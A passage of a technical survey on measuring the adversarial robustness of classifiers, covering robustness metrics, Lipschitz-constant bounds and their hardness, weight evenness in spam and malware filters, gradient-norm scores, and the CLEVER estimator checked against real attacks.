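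### Get worse when the model gets worse

A score should never improve when a model becomes easier to fool. Maloyan offers a proof of this property, *monotonicity*, for two metrics. The first is for systems that return a definite decision $h(x)$, such as a class or a verdict:

$$R_{class}(h) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[1 - \sup_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} \mathbb{I}\{h(x) \neq h(x')\}\Big].$$

The bracket equals 1 if no input $x'$ within distance ε of $x$ changes the decision, and 0 otherwise. $R_{class}$ is therefore the share of inputs whose decisions no permitted change can alter. The other metric, $R_{stab}$, is for models that generate text. It equals 1 minus the normalised value of the largest shift that a small change to the prompt can cause in the model's next-word probabilities along a fixed reference answer.

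Maloyan proves that neither metric falls when a developer strengthens the model's defence. The proof takes one step because the thesis defines a "strengthened defense" as one that doesn't increase the worst-case term inside the brackets for any input, and an average can't get worse if none of its terms do. The same argument would prove that any average is monotone, useful or not, if "stronger" meant "no worse on each term". Maloyan acknowledges that the result is "not a standalone theorem" and presents it as a check that the definition matches intuition.

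The condition also excludes many real defences. If a defence protects 30 previously vulnerable inputs out of 100 but exposes one that was safe, it raises $R_{class}$ by 0.29 but doesn't count as strengthened, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

A more demanding test would define "easier to fool" independently of the score. For example, if model B's minimum distortion is no larger than model A's on every input, B should not get the better score. $R_{class}$ passes, since if B keeps its decision on an input under every change within the budget, A must too. However, it passes because it is the quantity a defender wants to know, and computing it exactly requires checking every permitted change. In experiments, Maloyan uses one minus the attack success rate instead. The thesis shows that, under stated conditions and with enough samples, this figure is at least as high as $R_{class}$, so it can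 overstate the model's robustness. A defence that disrupts the attack's search without making the model harder to fool would also raise it.

Even valid certified distances can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose that inputs are points on a line and that each model chooses class A wherever A's logit exceeds B's. In the "steep" model, the difference between the two logits is $x$ up to $x = 5$ and rises ten times as fast after that. In the "gentle" model, the difference is $x - 1$ everywhere. At $x = 3$, the steep model's boundary is 3 units away and the gentle model's is 2, so the gentle model is easier to fool. But the global Lipschitz constant of the difference is 10 for the steep model and 1 for the gentle one. Dividing each difference at $x = 3$ by its constant gives certified distances of 0.3 and 2, which make the steep model look easier to fool.

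Maloyan's other two results have more content. One limits the vulnerability $V(h)$, the average rate at which a given mix of attacks produces an undesirable output:

$$V(h) \le 1 - R_{class}(h).$$

The share of inputs that $R_{class}$ counts as unsafe is an upper limit on the attack success rate if every attack stays within the budget ε and the system never produces undesirable outputs on unaltered inputs. Under these conditions, an attack can succeed only by changing a decision within the budget, which is possible only on an unsafe input. If 80% of decisions are safe, no mix of permitted attacks can succeed more than 20% of the time. If the system also fails on 3% of unaltered inputs, the limit rises to 23%. Prompt injections and jailbreaks, which override a language model's instructions or safeguards, generally fall outside the budget. For these attacks, Maloyan instead uses a curve fitted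 to data, which guarantees nothing. Finding a comparable bound for $R_{stab}$ remains an open problem.

The remaining result is that if a deterministic component $g$ passes its output to another deterministic component $f$, the combined system's $R_{class}$ is at least that of $g$, because any change to the input that leaves $g$'s output the same also leaves $f$'s output the same. For example, merging the labels "cat" and "dog" into "animal" after classification can't make a classifier easier to fool. This lemma is much less useful inside a neural network. Almost any change to an image alters the first layer's output, so that layer's $R_{class}$ is close to zero, and so is the lower bound it gives for the whole network.

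### Warn the user when the assumptions fail

Goodfellow also criticised CLEVER for failing silently. CLEVER assumes that the classifier is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its output changes at a limited rate, but rounding on a computer can break this assumption. A user who gets a good score can't tell whether the model is robust or the estimate has failed. Strictly speaking, rounding breaks the assumption for every function that isn't constant, because rounded outputs change in jumps, so a useful warning would have to detect when rounding makes the estimate unreliable.

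*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) responds that CLEVER avoids one source of vanishing gradients by using logits, and that it will probably escape a small region of masked gradients because it samples many points. This makes failures less likely, but the user still doesn't learn when one has occurred. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) calls for a separate metric that measures the extent of gradient masking without requiring a custom attack for each network. RobustBench's existing warning depends on running Square Attack. A score that samples gradients could at least report how many were exactly zero. That would catch many rounding problems, but not gradients that are merely noisy or point the wrong way.

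### Safe, tight and cheap

A score has to be safe, meaning that it never understates a model's vulnerability, and tight, meaning that it stays close to the true value. A score that rated every model as maximally vulnerable would be safe, need no attack or computation, and be impossible to game, but it would be useless for choosing between models.

Some real Lipschitz bounds are so large that they are nearly uninformative. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports that a transformer with 145 million parameters and a proved bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text. Matching the 39.4% accuracy of an ordinary baseline required raising the bound to $10^{264}$. Dividing a margin of 10 by that bound certifies a distance of $10^{-263}$, far below the computer's rounding error.

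*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that computing the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to approximate the constant within any fixed factor. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ versions can guarantee an error factor much smaller than the size of the network's description.

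Directly bounding the minimum distortion runs into a similar obstacle. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of about $\ln n$ of the true ℓ1 distortion, where $n$ is the number of neurons. For a million neurons, that factor is about 14. These worst-case results rule out a fast method that is tight on every network, but they don't show that every trained network is hard to measure, or that a bound has to be as loose as $10^{264}$.

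In practice, researchers have to trade off safety, tightness and speed. Exact calculation is safe and tight, but too slow for large networks. Multiplying the layers' norms is safe and fast, but Béthune and colleagues note that the result is often too high to give meaningful certificates. CLEVER is fast enough for ImageNet networks and can give much larger distances, but it estimates them by sampling, so they are not proven.

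Developers can ease the conflict by designing the network to suit the score. Béthune and colleagues study networks whose design keeps the Lipschitz constant at or below 1. With two classes, the absolute value of such a network's single output is a certified lower bound on the input's distance to the decision boundary, available without extra computation. The bound is exact if the output equals the signed distance to the boundary. A small network of this kind reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10.

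A score that requires a specially designed network doesn't help a defender who has to assess an ordinary network that somebody else trained. It can also make comparisons unfair. The specially designed network may get a larger certified distance simply because its Lipschitz constant is easier to bound, even if the ordinary network's true minimum distortion is larger.

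## How much can be read from the weights alone?

Linear classifiers escape the conflict between safety, tightness and speed, because a short formula gives their minimum distortion exactly. With two classes, a linear classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and picks a class by the sign of the total:

$$g(x) = w \cdot x + b.$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is the constant, or bias. The absolute value of $g(x)$ is the logit margin. With more than two classes, $w$ becomes the difference between the predicted class's weights and another class's, and the minimum distortion is the distance to the nearest boundary with another class.

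### The exact distance

A change $\delta$ to the input changes $g$ by $w \cdot \delta$, so the adversary has to make $w \cdot \delta$ cancel $g(x)$. The most that a change of size 1 can achieve is the *dual norm* of $w$:

$$\lVert w\rVert_* = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le 1} w\cdot\delta.$$

A change of size $s$ can therefore move $g$ by at most $s\lVert w\rVert_*$, and some change of that size does move it that far. The distance to the decision boundary is exactly

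$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert_*}.$$

Under an ℓ2 limit, the adversary's best move is straight along $w$, and the dual norm is the length of $w$. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the best move shifts every coordinate by the full allowance, so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. Under an ℓ1 limit, the best move puts the whole change on the coordinate whose weight has the largest absolute value, and the dual norm is that value. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* gives the general rule that under an ℓp limit, the dual norm is the ℓq norm of $w$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$.

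For example, if $w = (3,4)$, $b = -5$ and the input is $x = (3,4)$, then $g(x) = 9 + 16 - 5 = 20$. The minimum distortion is $20/5 = 4$ in ℓ2, $20/7 \approx 2.86$ in ℓ∞ and $20/4 = 5$ in ℓ1.

The table compares this classifier with one whose weights are $(5,0)$, showing how much an adversary can reduce each classifier's margin per unit of change.

| Limit on the change | Norm of the weights | $w=(3,4)$ | $w=(5,0)$ |
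|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 5 | 5 |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | 7 | 5 |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | 4 | 5 |

The two classifiers are equally sensitive under ℓ2. The second is less sensitive under ℓ∞ because it depends on only one coordinate, and the first is less sensitive under ℓ1 because it relies less heavily on any single coordinate. So even with two weights and an exact formula, which classifier is less sensitive depends on the threat model.

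The weights also leave out the margin. If the second classifier has the same bias as the first, its margin at $(3,4)$ is 10. Its minimum distortion in ℓ∞ is then $10/5 = 2$, which is less than the first classifier's 2.86 even though the second has lower sensitivity.

### Even weights in spam and malware filters

People who build filters for spam and malicious software often use linear classifiers, and they have tried to judge security from the weights alone. An adversary who rewrites a spam email wants to change as few words as possible, which is roughly an ℓ1 limit. The filter's sensitivity is then its largest weight. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, measure how evenly a filter spreads its weights over its $d$ features:

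$$E = \frac{\lVert w\rVert_1}{d\,\lVert w\rVert_\infty}.$$

This measure is the average absolute weight divided by the largest absolute weight. It equals 1 if all $d$ weights have the same magnitude and $1/d$ if only one is nonzero. The weights $(3,4)$ score 0.875 and $(5,0)$ scores 0.5. This ranking matches the ℓ1 row of the table and is the reverse of the ℓ∞ row.

*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) provides the best evidence that more even weights make a classifier harder to evade. It compared Drebin, a linear detector of malicious Android apps, with a version trained with caps on the size of each weight. Both used 10,000 features and were set to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless apps. When an attacker who knew all the weights changed two features per app, the ordinary detector's detection rate fell to 60%. The capped version's rate fell that far only after 15 changes.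 Its largest weight averaged 0.5, against about 2.5 for the ordinary detector, so each change helped the attacker much less. The caps slightly reduced detection of unaltered malware.

Evenness is a poor score for vulnerability, though. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) describes an experiment with 200 linear classifiers, each trained on a different set of 200 samples. The number of features an attacker had to change to evade each classifier had almost no correlation with the evenness of its weights. The researchers suggest that evenness fails because it ignores the data, which seems right. Doubling every weight while leaving the bias alone moves the boundary but doesn't affect $E$. A filter with perfectly even weights will still be easy to evade if it gives most spam a tiny margin.

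Evenness can also mislead when attackers can change features in only one direction, because $E$ treats every feature as if an attacker could either increase or decrease it. Demontis and colleagues trained several linear detectors of malicious PDF files. Attackers can easily add content to a PDF but can't easily remove any without breaking it, so the simulated attack could only increase features. One detector with a lower $E$ than the standard version held up better under this attack.

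### Multiplying the layers

A neural network alternates linear steps with simple nonlinear ones. In the commonest design, each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W_k$, adds a bias, and applies ReLU. The matrix stretches any change by at most its spectral norm, $\lVert W_k\rVert_2$. The bias shifts every input equally and so has no effect on differences, and ReLU never enlarges them. A change that passes through $K$ layers can therefore grow by at most the product of their norms:

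$$L \;\le\; \lVert W_1\rVert_2\,\lVert W_2\rVert_2 \cdots \lVert W_K\rVert_2.$$

In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) extend this bound to any network that software can differentiate automatically. They find each norm by the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector settles into the direction that the matrix stretches most. Their version doesn't need to write out the matrix, which would be enormous for the convolutional layers of an image classifier.

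The trouble is that a real change rarely gets the maximum stretch at every layer. A tiny network shows how far off the product can be:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x.$$

Two ReLU neurons can form a block that returns its input $x$ unchanged and so has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The first weight matrix sends $x$ to the pair $(x, -x)$, and the second subtracts one neuron's output from the other's. Each matrix has a spectral norm of $\sqrt{2}$, so the product of the norms, which is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, is 2. Ten such blocks in a row still return $x$ unchanged, but the bound is now $2^{10} = 1024$. The bound is loose because it allows for both neurons in a block being active at once, although at least one of them is off for every $x$.

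Trained networks show the same problem. Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with 20 neurons per layer on two-dimensional inputs, where a fine grid search closely approximates the true Lipschitz constant. They also computed SeqLip, a tighter bound that treats consecutive layers in pairs.

| Layers | Product of norms | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
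| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The constant found by grid search hardly changes between four and seven layers, while the product rises ninefold. At ten layers, the product is over 1,000 times too large. For AlexNet, an early and famous photograph classifier, the product is $3.62 \times 10^7$ and SeqLip's approximation is $5.45 \times 10^6$. A grid search over whole photographs is infeasible, so Scaman and Virmaux could only say that the product is probably well above the true constant.

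Errors in fast estimates of the Lipschitz constant affect comparisons between networks as well as certificates. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* reports that as networks trained on one small artificial dataset got wider, the exact constant rose only slightly, while the error of the fast estimates kept growing. A defender who compared the fast estimates could easily conclude that the wider network was much more fragile, when most of the difference came from estimation error.

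### Why nobody computes the exact constant

Within any region where the same neurons are active, a ReLU network is linear. With one hidden layer, its slope there is the matrix

$$W_2\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,W_1,$$

where $s$ contains a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of this matrix over all patterns $s$ that some input can produce. With 20 hidden neurons there are up to about a million patterns, which a computer can check one by one. With 100 there are up to $10^{30}$.

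Scaman and Virmaux prove the NP-hardness mentioned earlier by starting from the known hard problem of choosing numbers $s_i$ between 0 and 1 to maximize a quadratic expression $s^\top H s$, where $H$ is a given matrix that never makes the expression negative. They write $H$ as a sum of products $h_i h_i^\top$ and build a network with one output whose first weight matrix has the vectors $h_i$ as its columns. The squared length of the network's slope under pattern $s$ equals $s^\top H s$, and they ensure that every pattern can occur. A program that computed exact Lipschitz constants quickly would therefore solve the hard problem quickly too.

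Exact methods exist, but they take exponential time in the worst case. Formal verification, including the 2017 work of Katz and colleagues, tries to prove that a property holds for every possible input. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* describes formal verification programs as practical only for very small networks.

### Tighter bounds and what they cost

SeqLip improves on the product by accounting for how well neighbouring layers line up. The product is exact only if each layer's most-stretched output, after ReLU, points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. For random directions in a large network, even the most favourable pattern of active neurons passes on only about $1/\pi$ of the stretch. In the ideal case, SeqLip's estimate for a network with five linear layers would therefore be smaller than the product by a factor of $\pi^4$, or nearly 100. For the trained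 networks in the table, the factor was between 1.5 and 8, because their layers are not random and stretch in several directions.

A stronger method, LipSDP, dates from 2019 and uses a fact about individual neurons. If the input to a ReLU neuron changes by $u$, its output changes by some $v$ between 0 and $u$, so $v(u-v)$ is never negative. LipSDP looks for a nonnegative multiplier $\lambda_i$ for each neuron such that

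$$L^2\lVert\Delta x\rVert^2 - \lVert\Delta f\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i\, v_i(u_i - v_i)$$

holds for all changes $\Delta x$ and all values $v_i$, where $\Delta f$ is the resulting change in the output. The right side can't be negative, so the output can't change by more than $L$ times the input. Finding the smallest $L$ that works is a *semidefinite program*, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably when it is small enough.

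An example from Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, shows the gain. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ computes $|x|$, whose true constant is 1, and the product bound is 2. If $x$ changes by $\Delta$, the two neurons' inputs change by $\Delta$ and $-\Delta$. Setting both multipliers to 2 and $L$ to 1, the left side of the inequality minus the right side comes to

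$$\Delta^2 - (v_1+v_2)^2 - 2v_1(\Delta - v_1) - 2v_2(-\Delta - v_2) = (\Delta - v_1 + v_2)^2.$$

A square is never negative, so the method certifies the exact constant, 1. Huster and colleagues get the same answer by checking every pattern of active neurons.

Neither method helps with the block that returns $x$ unchanged. Both allow for all the neurons being active, in which case the block computes $2x$. Ten blocks then compute $1024x$, so LipSDP can't certify a bound below 1,024, the same as the crude product. This happens because LipSDP doesn't use the biases. Adding a bias of 1 to every hidden neuron makes both neurons in each block active when $x$ is near zero, and the chain then does multiply small changes by 1,024. The weight matrices are identical with and without the added biases, so any valid bound computed only from the matrices has to cover the worse case.

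Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* that changing only the biases of a ReLU network with one hidden layer can move its true Lipschitz constant anywhere from zero to a value proportional to the number of neurons.

LipSDP's computation also grows quickly with the network's depth, because a single matrix condition covers all the layers together. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) describes algorithms, called ECLipsE, that break this condition into small ones and solve them layer by layer, with each step passing a matrix to the next. Their running time grows in proportion to the number of layers, and according to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), their memory use doesn't grow with depth. A faster variant replaces the small problems with explicit formulas but gives a somewhat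 looser bound. The 2025 version can also restrict the calculation to inputs near a chosen point, which tightens the bound but requires more than the model file.

Kuang and colleagues tested a three-layer digit classifier, 100 neurons wide, for which the product of norms was 26.78. ECLipsE reduced this to 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds, and they expected LipSDP to take several times longer. A much simpler method, searching for the neuron rescaling that makes the product smallest without changing the function, gave 21.94 in 31 seconds. That is over half of ECLipsE's improvement in about a tenth of the time. This is one small network, but it suggests that the product is loose partly because training can produce one set of weights when an equivalent set would give a smaller product.

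The proof behind a sophisticated bound may also be wrong. Other researchers found counterexamples to LipSDP's original formulation, which allowed a more general matrix of multipliers. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses one multiplier per neuron, as in the inequality above, to avoid these counterexamples.

### Do large norms mean a weak network?

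Large layer norms do not necessarily make a network easy to fool, though many researchers have assumed they do and have trained networks to keep their norms small. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (Liang and Huang, 2020) proves that a network can have large layer norms without a large global Lipschitz constant, and a large global constant without being steep near real inputs.

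For the first, they show that every layer of a ReLU network can have an arbitrarily large norm while the network's constant is 0. Kuang and colleagues give a two-neuron example:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(1000x), \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y).$$

The product bound is a million. But $y$ is never negative, so $z$ is always 0.

The "steep" model described earlier is a simple example of the second, because its large global constant came from a slope well away from the input. Liang and Huang prove more generally that if the budget is too small for inputs of different classes to be changed into the same input, a network can classify everything correctly under attack and still have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant.

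*Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* reports the ℓ∞ norm of every layer in four kinds of image classifier, each trained on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks were far more robust, but their layer norms were about as large as those of the ordinary networks or larger. A score based on those norms would have ranked several of the ordinary networks as more robust than their adversarially trained counterparts. Because that score leaves out the margins, the experiment doesn't show that margin divided by the Lipschitz constant $L$ would get the order wrong.

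Liang and Huang also trained networks with penalties or limits on the layer norms. None had robust accuracy much above zero at a budget of 4/255. At the small budget of 1/255, the strongest ℓ∞ penalty reduced the robust accuracy of ResNet-18, a common design, from 37.0% to 20.0%, while a moderate limit on the spectral norms raised it to 43.2%. In these results, constraining the norms didn't consistently raise or lower robustness.

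Huster and colleagues instead attribute this weakness to the way people compute the Lipschitz constant, not to the constant itself. For 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the nearest image of a different class is at least 0.392 away in ℓ∞. They show how to construct a function whose Lipschitz constant guarantees the right answer for any change smaller than half that distance, or 0.196. This is about six times the customary budget of 8/255. The function stores the dataset and would be useless on new images, but it proves that a small Lipschitz constant is compatible with fitting the data and with strong guarantees.

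ReLU networks whose layer norms have a small product can't represent every function with a small Lipschitz constant. Huster and colleagues prove that, when input changes are measured in ℓ∞, the sizes of all the changes in a network's slope along a line, plus the absolute slopes at the two ends, can't add up to more than twice the product. For $|x|$, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, for a total of 4, so no ReLU network can compute $|x|$ with a product below 2. A function that zigzags more needs a larger product, even if it never gets any steeper. Penalising the product during training therefore also discourages changes in slope that the network may need to separate the classes.

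### Training the network to fit the bound

Kuang and colleagues address this problem by changing both the network and its training. They replace ReLU with a pair of functions, $\cos x$ and $\sin x$, for each neuron. The squares of their slopes always add up to 1, so no neuron goes flat, as the second neuron in the two-neuron example did. They also add the product of norms to the training loss as a penalty. A large network can usually compute almost the same function with many different sets of weights, and the penalty pushes training towards a set with a small product. They prove that, for a network with no nonlinear steps that has to return its input unchanged, the smallest possible product equals the true constant.

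They tested this on MNIST digits with ten limits on the Lipschitz constant, from 10 to 100, and compared it with four designs derived from semidefinite methods. Every method reached between 98.05% and 98.79% test accuracy at every limit. The new network had the lowest training loss at seven of the ten limits, and one of the older designs had the lowest at the three strictest. So the crude product can compete with much more elaborate bounds if the developers train the network for it.

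A lower training loss doesn't necessarily mean a more secure network, as a rough conversion from loss to margin shows. Suppose that all images have the same margin $m$ and only one rival class matters, so the loss is about $e^{-m}$. With the limit $L$ set to 100, the new network's loss of $8.4 \times 10^{-9}$ corresponds to a margin of about 18.6, and the formula $m/(\sqrt{2}L)$ gives a certified ℓ2 distance of 0.13. With the limit set to 10, the loss is $5.48 \times 10^{-4}$, some 65,000 times higher, and the margin is only about 7.5, but the certified distance is 0.53. By this estimate, the network with the much higher loss has the better guarantee, and both classify the test digits about equally well.

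Developers can also limit only part of a network. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) splits a classifier into an embedding network, which turns the image into a list of features, and a simple final classifier that works on those features. If the final classifier tolerates any change up to $\varepsilon$ in the features, and the embedding network has a Lipschitz constant of $L$ around the image, the whole system tolerates any change up to $\varepsilon/L$ in the image. If the final classifier is linear, the exact linear formula gives the distance to its decision boundary in feature space, so all the looseness in the bound comes from $L$.

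Khan and colleagues penalised the embedding network whenever random noise around a training image moved the features too far. With a final classifier that compares features to stored prototypes, the network kept about 52.9% accuracy on MNIST under PGD with a budget of 0.20, while all the networks trained without the penalty essentially collapsed. Because sampling can't prove any value of $L$, they call this robustness empirical, not certified.

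Limiting a network's sensitivity in one norm may also offer little protection against changes measured in another. Liang and Huang attacked a published CIFAR-10 network whose layers all had spectral norms of at most 1, which limits its sensitivity in ℓ2. Under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 8.4%, compared with 59.5% for the best networks of the time. Changing all 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so the network would have needed a margin of about 2.5 to guarantee that its answer stayed the same. The test gives little evidence about how well the network resists ℓ2 changes, which it was designed to withstand.

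It is still unclear how far this kind of training scales. MNIST is an easy dataset, and the transformer described earlier was only about half as accurate as an ordinary one when its proved bound was small.

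## What do gradients around real inputs add?

Bounds based only on a network's weights have to hold for every input, so a steep slope far from any real photograph can make them too loose to be useful. They also leave out the margin. A gradient at a real input shows how steep the network is where an adversary would start, and the network's output there gives the margin. Gradients also take little compute, because one backward pass gives the rate of change for every pixel.

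### The length of the loss gradient

The simplest score of this kind is the norm of the loss gradient, which IBM's toolbox averages over a test set and calls loss sensitivity. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, explain why it should track vulnerability. For a small enough change, the loss rises at a nearly constant rate, so the worst change of size ε raises it by about

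$$\varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x,y)\rVert_*,$$

where the star marks the dual norm, which under an ℓ∞ budget is the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. If the gradient is $(0.3, -0.1, 0.2)$, shifting each input by 0.01 in the worst direction raises the loss by about 0.006.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with convolutional networks of a single design, trained with several defences at many strengths. Networks with the same average gradient norm were about equally vulnerable to PGD, whichever defence they had. This is good support for such a simple score, but PGD could change each pixel by only 0.5% of its range, about a sixth of the usual limit, and the approximation gets worse as the changes get larger.

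Gradient norms also tend to grow with image size. Developers normally give a neuron with $d$ inputs starting weights of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which keeps the signal at a steady strength from layer to layer. A small ℓ∞ change, which shifts each input by at most $\varepsilon$, can then alter the neuron's output by about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{d}$ per input, or $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ in total. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that this $\sqrt{d}$ growth holds at initialisation for a wide class of ReLU networks, almost regardless of their layout. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the ℓ1 norm of an untrained network's gradient should be about seven times as large.

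Ordinary training doesn't remove this growth. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds no information, and trained similar networks on each size. Accuracy stayed the same, but the gradient norm still grew with $\sqrt{d}$, and the networks for larger images were easier to attack. Stronger adversarial training flattened the growth but eventually lowered accuracy.

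They also found that gradient norms were much higher on test images than on training images, and that the gap widened as training went on. A vendor who computes the score on training images will therefore make the model look safer than it is.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* proposes that a large loss gradient can also be a sign of gradient masking. One of its CIFAR-10 networks was trained on adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes a single step along the signs of the gradient. This network classified 77.0% of images correctly under FGSM with a budget of 8/255, but none under AutoAttack. In networks like this, the loss rises sharply close to the image and then falls again, so a single step overshoots the region of high loss. A large gradient norm would correctly indicate that such a network is fragile, but not how far the loss will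 rise.

The loss gradient is also a rate, not a distance, and multiplying the logits by a large constant shrinks it. Dividing the logit margin by the norm of the margin's own gradient fixes both problems. The result is exactly the minimum distortion for a linear classifier and a first estimate of it for any other. This estimate fails when the gradient norm grows a short way from the input, so using the largest norm in the neighbourhood would be safer.

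### CLEVER's theorem and its estimate

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* introduced CLEVER in 2018 to do this for networks of any size. The name stands for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness. "Cross" refers to the difference between two classes' logits. If the network predicts class $c$ for an input $x_0$, its margin over a rival class $j$ is $g_j(x) = f_c(x) - f_j(x)$. Let $L_j$ be the largest value of $\lVert\nabla g_j(x)\rVert_*$ at any point within distance $R$ of $x_0$. No change smaller than

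$$\min_{j \ne c}\;\min\left(\frac{g_j(x_0)}{L_j},\; R\right)$$

can alter the prediction.

This applies the reasoning behind the earlier bound, $m(x)/L$, to each rival class in turn. The cap at $R$ is necessary because $L_j$ covers only the region within that distance. The calculation has to include every rival because the runner-up doesn't always give the smallest safe distance. For example, a rival that trails by 2 with $L_j = 4$ gives a safe distance of 0.5, while one that trails by 3 with $L_j = 12$ gives 0.25.

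This theorem gives a certified bound if $L_j$ is known. Finding $L_j$ means searching for the steepest point in a region with thousands of dimensions, so CLEVER estimates it from random samples. For each rival class, it draws 1,024 random points within distance $R$ of the input, computes the gradient norm at each, and keeps the largest. It does this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima from 512,000 gradients.

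The largest gradient in the sample can't exceed the true maximum and will usually fall short of it. CLEVER tries to make up the difference with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. One of its main theorems concerns the maxima of larger and larger batches of independent samples. If these maxima, suitably rescaled, settle into any distribution at all, it belongs to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has an upper limit:

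$$G(y) = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{k}\right] \quad\text{for } y < a, \qquad G(y) = 1 \quad\text{for } y \ge a.$$

$G(y)$ is the probability that a batch's maximum is at most $y$, and $b$ and $k$ set the width and shape of the curve. The program finds the values of $a$, $b$ and $k$ that make the 500 observed maxima most likely, then uses the limit, $a$, as its estimate of $L_j$. The CLEVER score for that rival is

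$$\min\left(\frac{g_j(x_0)}{a},\; R\right),$$

and the score for the input is the smallest value over all rivals.

Suppose the margin is 2 and the fitted limit is 4, so the score is 0.5. If a small region that the samples missed has a gradient of 10, the theorem guarantees only a distance of $2/10 = 0.2$. An adversarial example could exist at a distance of 0.3, but a defender who trusts the score will assume there is none.

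The evidence that the Weibull curve suits real networks is fairly good but limited. On each of the 11 networks in the 2018 experiments, a statistical test found no significant mismatch for at least 93% of the images. This shows the curve describes the sampled maxima, but it does little to rule out a steep patch too small for the samples to hit. The theory also fits ReLU networks only loosely. Their gradient is constant within each linear region, so its norm can take only finitely many values. With enough samples in each batch, every batch would have the same maximum, leaving no variation to fit a curve to.

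The sampling is also slow. On one GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, a batch of 1,024 gradients took 5.0 seconds for ResNet-50, so 500 batches for one image and one rival class take about 42 minutes. Repeating this for all 999 rival classes in ImageNet would take about 29 days per image. The CLEVER team scored only three rivals per image on ImageNet and found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough for a stable result, though a stable result can still be wrong if all the batches miss the same patch.

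### How the scores compared with real attacks

Of the 11 networks, four classified MNIST digits, four CIFAR-10 images and three ImageNet images. The CLEVER team attacked them with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that works, and with an iterative version of FGSM. Both attacks succeeded on every correctly classified image. The results can be used to check the estimated lower bounds, because a true lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example can't exceed the distance to one that an attack has found.

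On ImageNet, the team used 100 images and aimed each attack at the least likely class, a random class, or the most likely wrong class. These are the shares of images for which CLEVER's ℓ2 score exceeded the distance at which Carlini-Wagner had already succeeded:

| Network | Least likely class | Random class | Most likely wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
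| Inception-v3 | 25% | 23% | 15% |

For Inception-v3, up to a quarter of the estimated safe distances were too large. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* notes that the excess was fairly small in these cases. But the table includes only the errors that this attack exposed, and a stronger attack might expose more. CLEVER's ℓ∞ scores never exceeded the attack distances on ImageNet, mainly because the scores were so low. For ResNet-50 with random targets, the average score was 0.002, while the better attack needed a distance of 0.012.

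The score did worse on some of the small networks. On an MNIST network with bounded ReLU, a defence that caps each neuron's output, the average ℓ2 score exceeded the average Carlini-Wagner distance for all three kinds of target, by as much as 41%. On a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the average score for the most likely wrong class was 0.599, but the average attack distance was only 0.262.

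Still, CLEVER was a big improvement on an older way of estimating Lipschitz constants, which measures slopes between pairs of random points. For the undefended convolutional CIFAR-10 network, with the least likely class as the target, the older method gave an average distance of 2.63 and CLEVER gave 0.156. The attack succeeded at 0.836, so the older method's figure was about three times too large.

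A score might fail as a bound and still rank networks correctly. The team also ran attacks that accepted any wrong class, using 100 test images for each of the small networks, with these average ℓ2 results:

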